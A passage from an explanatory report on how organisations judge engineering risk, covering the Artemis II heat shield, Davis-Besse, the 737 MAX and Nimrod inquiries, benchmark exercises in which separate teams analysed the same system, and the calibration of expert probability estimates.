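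Replacing the shield would have caused a long delay, so NASA kept it and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to shorten the time in which gas could build up. An independent review team agreed with NASA's explanation of the damage. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist who had flown on the first Shuttle mission after Columbia, did not think NASA understood the problem well enough to fly a crew, and saw the same kind of reasoning that had preceded both Shuttle losses. Isaacman reviewed the decision in January 2026 with outside experts he had invited, including Camarda, and decided to go ahead.

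Artemis II's four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026 and came home safely. NASA had much better grounds for accepting the heat shield fault than it had for accepting the faults in the O-rings or Starliner's thrusters, because it had reproduced the damage in tests and changed the flight to avoid the conditions that caused it. But the safety of the new reentry path still depended on NASA's explanation of the damage being right, and Artemis II was the first flight to use that path with this shield. One safe return can't show how large the margin was, just as 24 safe Shuttle flights couldn't show that the O-rings would hold in the cold.

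## Inquiries into decisions to keep operating

NASA has to approve every launch, but a reactor or an airliner already in service keeps running until somebody stops it. Stopping it costs money immediately, while the danger of continuing is usually uncertain. Official inquiries have reconstructed three decisions to keep operating: the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio ran past an inspection deadline, the Boeing 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash, and the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft stayed in service on the basis of a poor safety case.

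### Seven more weeks at Davis-Besse

In spring 2001, staff at the Oconee nuclear station in South Carolina found large cracks in several nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the steel lid of a reactor vessel. The cracks ran around the tubes, so a nozzle could snap off and let cooling water escape through the hole. In August the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting longer. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

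The NRC had good reason to expect cracks at Davis-Besse, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). All six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and three had the more dangerous cracks that run around the tube. FirstEnergy hadn't recently inspected all of its nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that leaks were likely.

The plant's operating rules allowed no leak through the vessel or its nozzles, and required a shutdown within 36 hours of finding one. But nobody could confirm a leak without stopping the reactor. NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown under this rule, so they instead drafted an order on the ground that a hazardous condition might exist. They had no guidance for such an order. In 28 years the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after discovering control room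 staff asleep on duty.

The staff borrowed the NRC's guidance for changes to a plant's licence, which lists five principles. The plant should comply with the regulations, keep several layers of defence, keep adequate safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage and monitor the parts concerned. In mid-September the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only the first principle, and they later doubted that it met even that one.

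At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the draft order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to change the agency's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor 7°F cooler, assign an operator to start emergency cooling after an accident, and shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials regarded the measures as "window dressing". Others thought the dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly, but the NRC later learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

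### An estimate above the limit

The NRC also calculated the risk of waiting. It put the chance that a nozzle would crack and open a medium-sized hole at 2 × 10⁻² per year, and FirstEnergy supplied a figure of 2.7 × 10⁻³ for the chance that such a hole would lead to core damage. Multiplying the two gives a 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ chance of core damage per year. The NRC put the risk for the extra seven weeks at about 5 × 10⁻⁶, although simply prorating the yearly rate gives nearly 7 × 10⁻⁶.

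| Added risk of core damage | NRC's estimate | Level its guidance treated as too high |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Probability over seven weeks | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

So the estimated risk was five to ten times the level the NRC's own guidance allowed. Officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because the situation was temporary and the NRC had allowed much higher risks at other plants. That might be a good argument, but nobody wrote it down at the time. The assessment that the NRC sent FirstEnergy a year after the decision didn't fully explain how the plant had met the five principles.

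It is also unclear how much the probability estimate influenced anyone. One official wanted the shutdown order because the data were too poor to support a low probability. Some accepted the February date largely because of the estimate, while another recommended accepting the date but told GAO that he had ignored the estimate.

In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven the decision "in large part". GAO found no records to support or refute this conclusion. The NRC's chairman rejected it in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), saying the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the nozzles raised no significant safety concern that would rule out the delay. But Steven Long, a member of that staff, told the commissioners that he was one of three people who had voted for the shutdown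 order in a show of hands at a meeting where managers outnumbered technical reviewers.

Both accounts could be accurate. GAO found that some staff were worried about continued operation, but none told managers that a nozzle was likely to break off. As with Challenger, people who wanted to stop in effect had to show that continuing was unsafe.

### What the calculation left out

When FirstEnergy inspected the reactor in March 2002, it removed about 900 pounds (400 kg) of boric acid from the lid and found three cracked nozzles and a cavity the size of a pineapple. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through the cracks and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had bulged and begun to crack. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

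The NRC's earlier calculation covered only broken nozzles and, if anything, overstated that risk. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the chance of losing a nozzle at about 1 in 100 per year, half the earlier figure. But its estimates also imply about a 1 in 5 chance that the cavity would open a hole in the year before it was discovered, although most such holes would have been small. To get these figures, the analysts had to ask experts how big the cavity had probably been a year earlier and how long it had been growing.

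The damaged lid and faults in the emergency cooling system found later in 2002 together added about 6 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 170, to the probability of core damage over that year. The NRC's original estimate isn't directly comparable because it ignored the cooling system faults. The damaged lid alone added more than 10⁻⁴ over the year, at least about twice the NRC's original yearly figure.

Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticise the staff's decision about cracks because of corrosion they didn't know about. He was right that the staff had predicted the cracks well. But two of GAO's criticisms would apply even if the lid had been intact: the estimate exceeded the NRC's own limits, and nobody recorded the reasoning.

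The NRC could also have known more about the corrosion. It had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and in 1987 two plants found significant corrosion on their vessel lids. An industry study then concluded that concentrated acid could corrode up to four inches of steel a year. But the staff who assessed Davis-Besse thought leaking coolant would flash into steam and leave a dry, harmless powder.

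Meanwhile, evidence was accumulating at the plant. Workers cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed to before, and FirstEnergy came to treat this as routine maintenance. Filters in the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them, but told GAO that he wouldn't have considered them significant. The people looking at the rust didn't have the relevant project memory, although it was in the NRC's files. In 1999 the NRC had abolished the office responsible for reviewing operating experience.

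A numerical limit made the evidence easier to dismiss. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage from the cooling system. The rate at Davis-Besse had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, which was still well below the limit, so the inspectors didn't pursue it. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak that caused the cavity was only about 0.025 gallons a minute.

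Some of the information the NRC received was also false. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) records that FirstEnergy's nuclear company agreed to pay that amount and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations. A jury later convicted a former manager of concealing information from the NRC and making false statements to it, including that past inspections of the lid were adequate to assure safe operation.

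GAO did "not necessarily question" the decision, given what the NRC knew at the time, but it recommended specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC disagreed at first and later wrote a procedure. Under the version in NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020), staff document the options, assumptions and reasons, so a later reviewer should be able to see how managers used their judgement. It also warns managers against favouring the existing situation or looking for evidence that supports what they already believe. Managers still have to use judgement because the procedure has no formula for combining the evidence, as the NRC thinks the inputs to a decision differ too much.

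### Four seconds on the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017, as the latest version of an airliner in service since the 1960s. Boeing had added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly even when the plane's angle was safe.

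Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, so it didn't rate this failure as catastrophic. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rules would have prohibited it from relying on one sensor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement alone. A failed sensor would also set off several alarms, which pilots would have to interpret while the nose was dropping. A month later an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Engineers could therefore carry the assumption about how pilots would react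 from one analysis to the next without anyone testing it under realistic conditions. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the checking.

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, and that crew had regained control by switching off the tail's electric motor, as an off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested. Their written report left out much of what had happened, including this remedy, so it did not pass the remedy on to the next crew, much as Hayes and Maslen would expect of a brief database entry.

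In November the FAA told airlines to make sure pilots knew to switch off the motor. The following month its analysts estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor, but at high speed they couldn't move the tail by hand, and they switched it back on. The FAA grounded the fleet three days after the crash, when most other regulators had already done so.

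The estimate of fifteen crashes was a weaker case for grounding the aircraft at once than it may appear, because it covered several decades and thousands of aircraft, most of which Boeing hadn't yet built. Spread evenly over 45 years, that would mean one crash every three years. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying by March 2019, so the expected number of crashes in the few months before a software fix would have been far below one.

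The weakness in this reasoning is that the expected number of crashes depended on an assumption about how often pilots would fail to respond correctly, and the Lion Air crash had just shown that assumption to be doubtful. The crash had also come within about 18 months of the aircraft entering service, when the fleet was still small, which would have been surprising at a rate as low as the estimate implied. For the estimate to be right, either Lion Air had been very unlucky or the new instructions to pilots had to make the aircraft much safer, and the FAA had little evidence that they would.

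After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and poor oversight by the FAA. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), it also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but the technical reviews reached similar conclusions on the assumptions about pilots.

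### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was leaking fuel touching an exposed hot-air pipe. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls this a purely technical failure. The British government had commissioned Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider background, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

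The Ministry of Defence required a safety case even for aircraft that had been flying for decades. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, drew up the Nimrod's safety case with the ministry's project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

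Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If they already assumed it was safe, the safety case could only confirm that, and they had little reason to search hard for hazards. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. The ministry accepted the work with little challenge. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats the description of the ministry as having "outsourced its thinking".

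The 30-year record was much weaker evidence of safety than people assumed. If 30 Nimrods had each flown 500 hours a year for 30 years without a fatal fire of this kind, they would have flown 450,000 hours in total. By the 3/n rule, that would rule out only rates higher than about one such fire per 150,000 flight hours.

The aircraft had also changed, and the changes created the hazard. Engineers added more hot-air ducting about a decade after the Nimrod entered service, and in 1982, during the Falklands War, they added equipment for refuelling in the air. Fuel could overflow during refuelling, so earlier flights provided no evidence about that danger. Airliner certifiers, who also rely on past service, are supposed to ask what has changed.

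In November 2004, while BAE Systems was still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct failed on another Nimrod and damaged the structure around it. Engineers could have taken this warning as a reason to recheck every place where fuel could reach hot metal.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. It is convincing that the risks would have been identified, because an inspector could have found the hot pipe and the fuel. Preventing the loss would also have required someone to pay for a modification when, as Haddon-Cave told an Oil & Gas UK conference, the ministry was going through a major reorganisation and funding cuts.

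### How the written case went wrong

In all three cases there was plenty of paperwork, but it didn't test the belief that mattered most.

| Decision | Belief that the paperwork left untested | Contrary evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Broken nozzles were the only serious danger | Rust, clogged filters and corroded lids at other plants |
| 737 MAX | Pilots would respond correctly and quickly | A ten-second response in a simulator, then the Lion Air crash |
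| Nimrod | Thirty years of flying showed that the aircraft was safe | The added refuelling equipment and a failed duct in 2004 |

These cases needed different remedies. At Davis-Besse, the NRC could accept a risk estimate above its own limits because nobody had committed in advance to what number would mean a shutdown. The NRC needed something like the "line in the sand" that Hayes's shift managers drew. For the 737 MAX, Boeing needed to test ordinary airline crews in a simulator with all the alarms sounding, because more analysis of the same kind would have used the same assumption about pilots. For the Nimrod, engineers needed to compare the aircraft as it was then with the aircraft as it had been when it built up its good record.

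Independent review offered less protection than it seemed to. QinetiQ's involvement made the Nimrod safety case look more trustworthy, but Haddon-Cave criticised both QinetiQ and the ministry for not asking intelligent questions. A reviewer can confirm that every conclusion follows from the assumptions and still miss a false assumption.

Specialists at the NRC and the FAA objected without success, while other experts chose the assumptions or supported the decision, so the inquiries don't show whether expert judgement is better than paperwork. They do show that when experts record a judgement as an assumption or a rating, later readers may take it for an established fact.

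### Hindsight and the decisions nobody investigated

The NRC's inspectors saw the rust at Davis-Besse among several thousand problem reports that a plant's staff write each year. Anyone who has seen a photograph of the cavity will find the rust alarming. To judge how strong a warning it was, we would need to know how often other plants had clogged filters and rust but a sound reactor lid.

Investigators also choose which causes to emphasise. The safety specialists Hollnagel and Macleod argue in *The imperfections of accident analysis* that finding a cause is a psychological and social process that can never be completely free of bias. They point out that people constantly trade thoroughness for efficiency, and that this usually works. If investigators find that an inspector skipped a report, they may have found something that inspectors do every week. Reiman and Rollenhagen add that people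 can explain almost any accident afterwards using the theory of safety they already held, so even a disaster may not change their minds.

The cause an inquiry identifies affects the remedy. Dekker (2002) describes an "old view" of accidents in which the system is basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to it. Haddon-Cave came close to this view when he named individuals and described "incompetence, complacency and cynicism", although he also blamed the ministry's leadership and priorities. Replacing those individuals would help if they were the main problem, but if budget cuts and reorganisation had left nobody with time to question the safety case, their replacements would probably have accepted it too.

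Documents written before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight. The NRC's staff recorded in September 2001 that Davis-Besse failed four of the five principles, and the FAA's analysts produced their estimate three months before the Ethiopian crash. Knowledge of the outcome can't have influenced either document, but it could easily have influenced what people told investigators about their doubts.

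But even perfect records of these three decisions would leave out similar decisions that ended well. The operator of another reactor, D.C. Cook unit 2 in Michigan, also asked to inspect its nozzles after the December 2001 deadline. The NRC agreed to mid-January, partly because the reactor had already been shut down for about a month that autumn. GAO mentions this decision only in a footnote. The NRC told GAO that it makes about 1,500 licensing decisions a year by the process it used for Davis-Besse.

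Suppose that 300 of those 1,500 decisions had equally thin records, and that one of the 300 turned out badly. An inquiry into that one would correctly report that nobody had documented the reasoning. It couldn't show that the other 299 ended without harm, or whether well-documented decisions had better outcomes.

To test whether well-reasoned decisions to keep operating turn out better, a regulator could draw a random sample of past decisions, including many that nobody questioned. Reviewers who didn't know the outcomes would grade the reasoning in each file, and the regulator would compare the grades with what happened. Serious accidents are too rare for this comparison, but later inspections often show whether a part was in the condition the decision assumed.

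## Tests of whether separate teams reach the same risk analysis

An inquiry usually has only one analysis of the system to examine, so it can't show whether another competent team would have reached a different result. Researchers can test this with a benchmark exercise, in which several teams analyse the same system separately. If the written method fully determined the answer, their results would match apart from slips. Large differences mean the analysts made choices that the method left open and that someone reading only one analysis would probably not notice.

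If two teams' estimates differ a hundredfold, at least one is badly wrong. Most of these exercises can't show which, because nobody knows the true frequency of events such as a large ammonia tank bursting.

### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

In the ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001), seven European teams analysed the risks of an ammonia store at a real industrial site. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of uncertainties in risk analysis of chemical establishments*. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of liquid ammonia and ten smaller pressurised tanks, and ammonia arrived by ship, truck and pipeline. All the teams had the same documents, one visit to the site and the same answers to their questions. Their risk estimates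 differed widely, as they had in an earlier European exercise with eleven teams.

The teams first looked for hazards, using HAZOP, checklists or diagrams similar to fault trees. Their lists differed a good deal in detail, but every team found the most important accidents. The teams disagreed far more about numerical estimates. Six teams estimated frequencies for the same eleven accidents. Their figures for a break in one 10-inch pipe ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, a factor of 20,000.

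Most of that disagreement came from how much pipe the teams counted, how long they assumed it was in use, and which causes of damage they included, rather than from the break rate. Several teams started from nearly the same rate, about 10⁻⁷ breaks per metre of pipe per year. One of them counted 100 metres of pipe and assumed it was in use for only 20 hours a year, which gives 100 × 10⁻⁷ × 20/8,760, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Another counted 800 metres in constant use and got 7 × 10⁻⁵. The team with the highest estimate counted only 10 metres but added damage from external impacts, which accounted for most of its estimate.

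The project's coordinators then fixed the pipe lengths, operating hours and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the accidents. The last column compares the teams' estimates of how far away the gas could still kill about 1 percent of people exposed for half an hour.

| Accident | Frequency, first round | Frequency, shared assumptions | Lethal distance |
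|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 | 43 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 | 19 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 | 3 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,000 | 7 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 | 150 |
| Pressurised storage tank ruptures | 26 | 33 | 7 |

Nearly all of the disagreement about the pipe disappeared when the analysts used the same assumptions. Lauridsen and colleagues consider this part of the spread a shortcoming of the exercise, because analysts working closely with a plant's staff could have asked how long the pipe was.

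The same remedy did little for the truck's loading arm. One team had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published failure rates existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and its guesses dominated the total. Without that team, the spread would have been about 40. But leaving out a cause for lack of data amounts to setting its probability at zero, and it is plausible that a truck would drive off while still connected, so the outlier could be closer to the truth than the other five estimates.

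For the truck's tank the spread grew, because one team's recalculated figure was more than 600 times its first.

The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a release. When liquid ammonia spills onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8 to 60 percent. Their estimates of the lethal distance for a ruptured ship's tank ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. For the big refrigerated tank, the main problem was that the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the entire contents escaped at once, others that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one that part of the roof failed. The results were much closer where the physics was well understood, as with the flow from a short pipe.

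Differences like these could change a planning decision. A planner who wanted to keep housing outside the lethal distance for a burst pressurised tank would draw the line at 570 metres using one team's figures and at 3,800 metres using another's. The teams' results were closer when they combined all the accidents and their frequencies. Dutch rules for new plants limited the chance of death for someone living at a given spot to one in a million per year. Five teams put the average distance to that limit between 820 and 1,676 metres.

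Teams may also underestimate their own uncertainty. Lauridsen and colleagues cite a 1980s exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' results.

### Agreement about the order

The six teams that used probabilities agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. In the first round, all six rated the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident, and four rated the failure of the ship's loading arm as the most likely. In the recalculated figures, all six had the loading arm as the most likely, but only four still had the truck's tank as the least likely.

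This supports using risk analysis mainly to compare options, as the experts whom Downer and Ramana describe prefer to do. However, the teams could draw on many of the same published failure rates, so some of their agreement may come from shared data.

The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require instead of estimating probabilities, and ranked the accidents in almost the reverse order. It placed the truck's tank among the most likely accidents because it thought the tank could rupture after one or two failures, and the ship's arm among the least likely because it thought that accident would need more than three. Lauridsen and colleagues object that such a count ignores how strong each barrier is.

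### A shared manual

In *Benchmark risk analysis models* (2002), Ale, Golbach and colleagues compared five sets of methods and software available in the Netherlands and found much closer agreement. The participants analysed an imaginary plant and were supposed to follow the "coloured books", the Dutch guidelines for this kind of analysis. Their results were largely within a factor of ten of one another, which Ale and colleagues considered a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises.

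Every participant still departed from the books somewhere, sometimes because the software required it, sometimes because the prescribed method seemed impractical, and sometimes because the analysts preferred another method on principle. Ale and colleagues did not expect the authorities to notice such departures. They thought further improvement would be difficult unless the law made the books compulsory.

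The books may not explain the whole difference between the two exercises, because the Dutch participants worked within one national tradition and on a different plant from the ASSURANCE teams. But the Dutch participants agreed best about accidents that the books covered and less where the method was less established, which suggests that the books helped. The ASSURANCE teams had published data too, but they chose different sources and sometimes took different numbers from the same source.

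### Predicting what operators will do

Nuclear risk assessments also need the probability that operators will fail at a task, such as isolating a leak in time. Analysts estimate it by human reliability analysis, using factors such as the time available, procedures, training and instruments. Two studies compared these estimates with the performance of real crews in a simulator, so they could test accuracy as well as agreement.

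NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the larger study. Fourteen crews of licensed operators handled simulated emergencies in Halden, Norway, and thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often the crews would fail at particular tasks. The crews didn't know which emergencies they would face, and the staff who assessed their performance hadn't seen the predictions. The crews faced two types of emergency, each in an easier and a harder version. In one, a tube broke in a steam generator, where water from the reactor heats a separate supply of water to make steam. In the other, the steam generators lost that separate supply.

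In *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, Liao, Forester and colleagues (2016) compared estimates for the same task after removing the highest and the lowest. The remaining estimates differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the broken tube and about ten for the loss of water. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, and the teams did not rank the tasks in the same order. Some teams' estimates for the easiest and hardest tasks were less than a factor of ten apart.

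The analysts systematically underestimated the failure rates for the hardest tasks. In one of these tasks, each crew had opened a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure and then tried to close it, but the valve stayed partly open. The crew had five minutes to give the order to close a second valve in the same line. The indicator wrongly showed the relief valve as closed for seven crews, all of which failed, and correctly showed it as open for the other seven, none of which failed.

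One team had predicted a failure rate of 2.5 percent for the version with the wrong indicator. If that were right and the crews were independent, the chance of all seven crews failing would be about six in a trillion. The team had assumed that a crew following the emergency procedure would already understand the situation, so it estimated only the chance of a slip in carrying out the steps. Its method, ASEP, also allowed it to include errors of diagnosis, but this was optional. The NRC study attributes the omission either to poor guidance on when to use the option or to the option's existence. Other teams recognised the difficulties that crews would face but didn't raise their failure probabilities to match.

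These results don't give the failure rates of real plants. The researchers designed some scenarios to be unusually hard and set strict deadlines, and several crews that missed a deadline completed the task soon afterwards. Fourteen crews are also too few to test estimates for easy tasks, because no failures in 14 attempts is compatible with a failure rate from about 0.01 percent to 13 percent.

The international study couldn't separate the effect of a method from the effect of the people using it. The second study, at a US plant's simulator, had only four crews, but nine analyst teams took part, with two or three using each method. Their estimates differed by a factor of about 10 to 30 for most tasks, and by about 1,000 for the task they all considered the easiest. Part of the reason was that two of the three teams using one method left out the chance that a crew would notice and correct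 its own mistake, while the third included it. On the hardest task, which all four crews failed, only the teams using ASEP avoided underestimating the danger. ASEP had also produced the 2.5 percent in Norway, so a method's name is a poor guide to how accurate a particular analysis will be.

### Rating events and listing failures

Many safety decisions use a risk matrix rather than a long calculation, but assessors still disagree. Karanikas and Kaspers (2016), in *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, asked ten accident investigators at a large European airline to judge the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for 12 real events. Their agreement was low to moderate. In a separate test of experienced pilots' judgement, only 4 of 14 were reliable enough to use as experts, and that reliability depends partly on calibration. Karanikas and Kaspers urge organisations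 to distinguish experience from expertise.

People also seem to disagree when they use a risk matrix they know. In *How subjective is technical risk assessment?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, the safety researchers David Provan and Drew Rae discuss a 2019 study by Kosovac, Davidson and Malano. In the study, 77 professionals at four Melbourne water authorities each rated seven hypothetical projects using their own organisation's method. The scores for every project varied widely, even among colleagues at the same authority. Rae points out that the project descriptions were only a couple of paragraphs long, so people may have rated consistently but imagined different projects.

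In 2009, two teams from hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately carried out an FMEA, a bottom-up listing of possible failures. They analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams described the process in the same five main steps. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how much the teams missed. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or about a third. If the second team's own list of 50 was about a third of all failures, there would be about 150 in total, and the two teams together listed 83. This calculation assumes that every failure was equally easy to find and that the teams worked independently. Some failures are more obvious than others, so the true total is probably higher.

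The teams also gave very different scores to the failures they found. In this kind of FMEA, teams rate severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three ratings to decide what to fix first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, argue that the multiplication is invalid because the ratings only give an order, so a 4 doesn't mean twice as much as a 2. A failure rated 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection scores 192, as does one rated 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point gives 256 in the first case but only 216 in the second, so a small difference of opinion can change the priorities. In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012), the same researchers recommend keeping the joint mapping of the process, where the teams had agreed,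 but not relying on the scores to set priorities.

### Agreement without accuracy

Organisations can make analysts agree more by specifying more of the choices in the method. The order of the work, the arithmetic and the form of the result are easy to standardise. With more effort, a manual can also supply failure rates and define terms such as "catastrophic rupture". It is much harder to write down in advance what an analyst should notice about a particular system, such as an indicator that could mislead a crew. The analyst also has to decide whether the manual's figures suit the plant.

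But teams that share a rule can all make the same error. In the harder version of the emergency where the steam generators lost their water supply, two of the three level gauges stuck above the level at which the procedure required crews to start emergency cooling. Seven of ten crews failed to start it before the steam generators ran dry. The analysts also had to predict whether crews that missed this deadline would start the cooling within the next 25 minutes. Many used a common rule that one failure makes the next more likely, or at least no less likely. All seven crews did start the cooling in that time. Seven successes are limited evidence, but many of the predicted failure rates were above the range they supported.

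The teams' estimates for this type of emergency were also closer together than those for the broken tube. Liao and colleagues suggest the shared rule as one possible reason. Another possible reason is that the teams had seen the results for the broken tube before making these predictions.

Both hospital teams also failed to list missed doses, although these were the most common problem with the two antibiotics in the trust's own incident reports, accounting for seven of the 22 relevant reports over three years. Comparing the two teams' lists would not have revealed the omission. The teams had relied on their own knowledge and experience, and Shebl and colleagues conclude that such teams probably need other sources of information too.

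A single team can also hide its disagreements by discussing them until everyone accepts one score. In *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), an FMEA of a method for positioning patients, two physicists first scored each failure independently. The team then settled their differences by discussion and didn't formally record them. A reader of the final scores can't tell whether the physicists had differed by one point or by six. Keeping both sets of scores would have taken almost no effort, and a reviewer could have used them to decide which failures to examine again.

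## How accurate experts' probability estimates are

Researchers can test experts' accuracy by asking them questions with known answers and checking how close they get. They can learn more this way than by comparing separate teams' estimates, which can't show which team is right.

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses a jar of marbles to explain the difference between accuracy, certainty and calibration. Suppose the jar holds 250 marbles. An estimate of 240 is more accurate than one of 230. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the number is between 240 and 260 is more certain than someone who is 90 percent sure that it is between 150 and 350. Calibration is how well an expert's stated confidence matches how often the expert is right, so one jar is not enough to judge it. If an expert gives 90 percent ranges for 100 jars, about 90 of the ranges should contain the true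 number. If only 60 do, the expert is overconfident.

An expert who always gives very wide ranges may be well calibrated but of little help. Others whose best guesses are usually close may still give ranges that are much too narrow, which is dangerous in safety work because it makes bad outcomes look impossible.

### Where an expert's advantage could come from

Rae and Alexander consider three reasons why an expert might forecast better than a lay person.

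Experts may know facts that other people don't, but this may not help them much with major accidents, which are rare and may not resemble the system in question. Even with plenty of data, the advantage can be small. In one experiment, insurance underwriters judged death rates in the population only slightly better than lay people did, although they worked with such figures regularly. Knowing about past cases can also make experts overconfident, so that they give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

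Experts may understand what causes an outcome, as a structural engineer does when calculating whether a beam will hold. This causal knowledge helps most when a few physical laws from one field determine the result, and least when it is unclear what the model should include. For example, scientists can predict the warming from a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions much more accurately than anyone can predict how governments will respond. The forecasting researcher Armstrong doubts that deep expertise adds much even here. He thinks forecasts improve with a little knowledge of the field but not with more.

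Some people may be better at forecasting in general. A large competition identified "superforecasters", who were unusually good at predicting events in the news. But many of the questions were about politics, so the winners may just have known more about current affairs. Past performance is also the only way to identify such people, and nobody has a long record of predicting rare accidents.

Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only on well-understood local causes. In the example of the airliner's power converter, the thermal engineer said that a temperature sensor downstream would hardly react if the coolant stopped. The engineer's training is a good reason to believe that claim, which is about a local cause, but a much weaker reason to believe the engineer's estimate of how often the whole aircraft will catch fire.

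Studies that compare experts with the public are very weak evidence of how accurately specialists judge systems they work on every day. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, reviewed nine of them and found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately, or even differently. But according to Rae and Alexander, an earlier review had criticised studies of this kind for measuring disagreement between the groups rather than accuracy. The "experts" in one of the most influential studies included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist.

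### Regularity and feedback

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgement, and Klein for studying how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions quickly. The first condition is that the environment is regular enough for the same cues to keep leading to the same outcomes. The second is that the expert has had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

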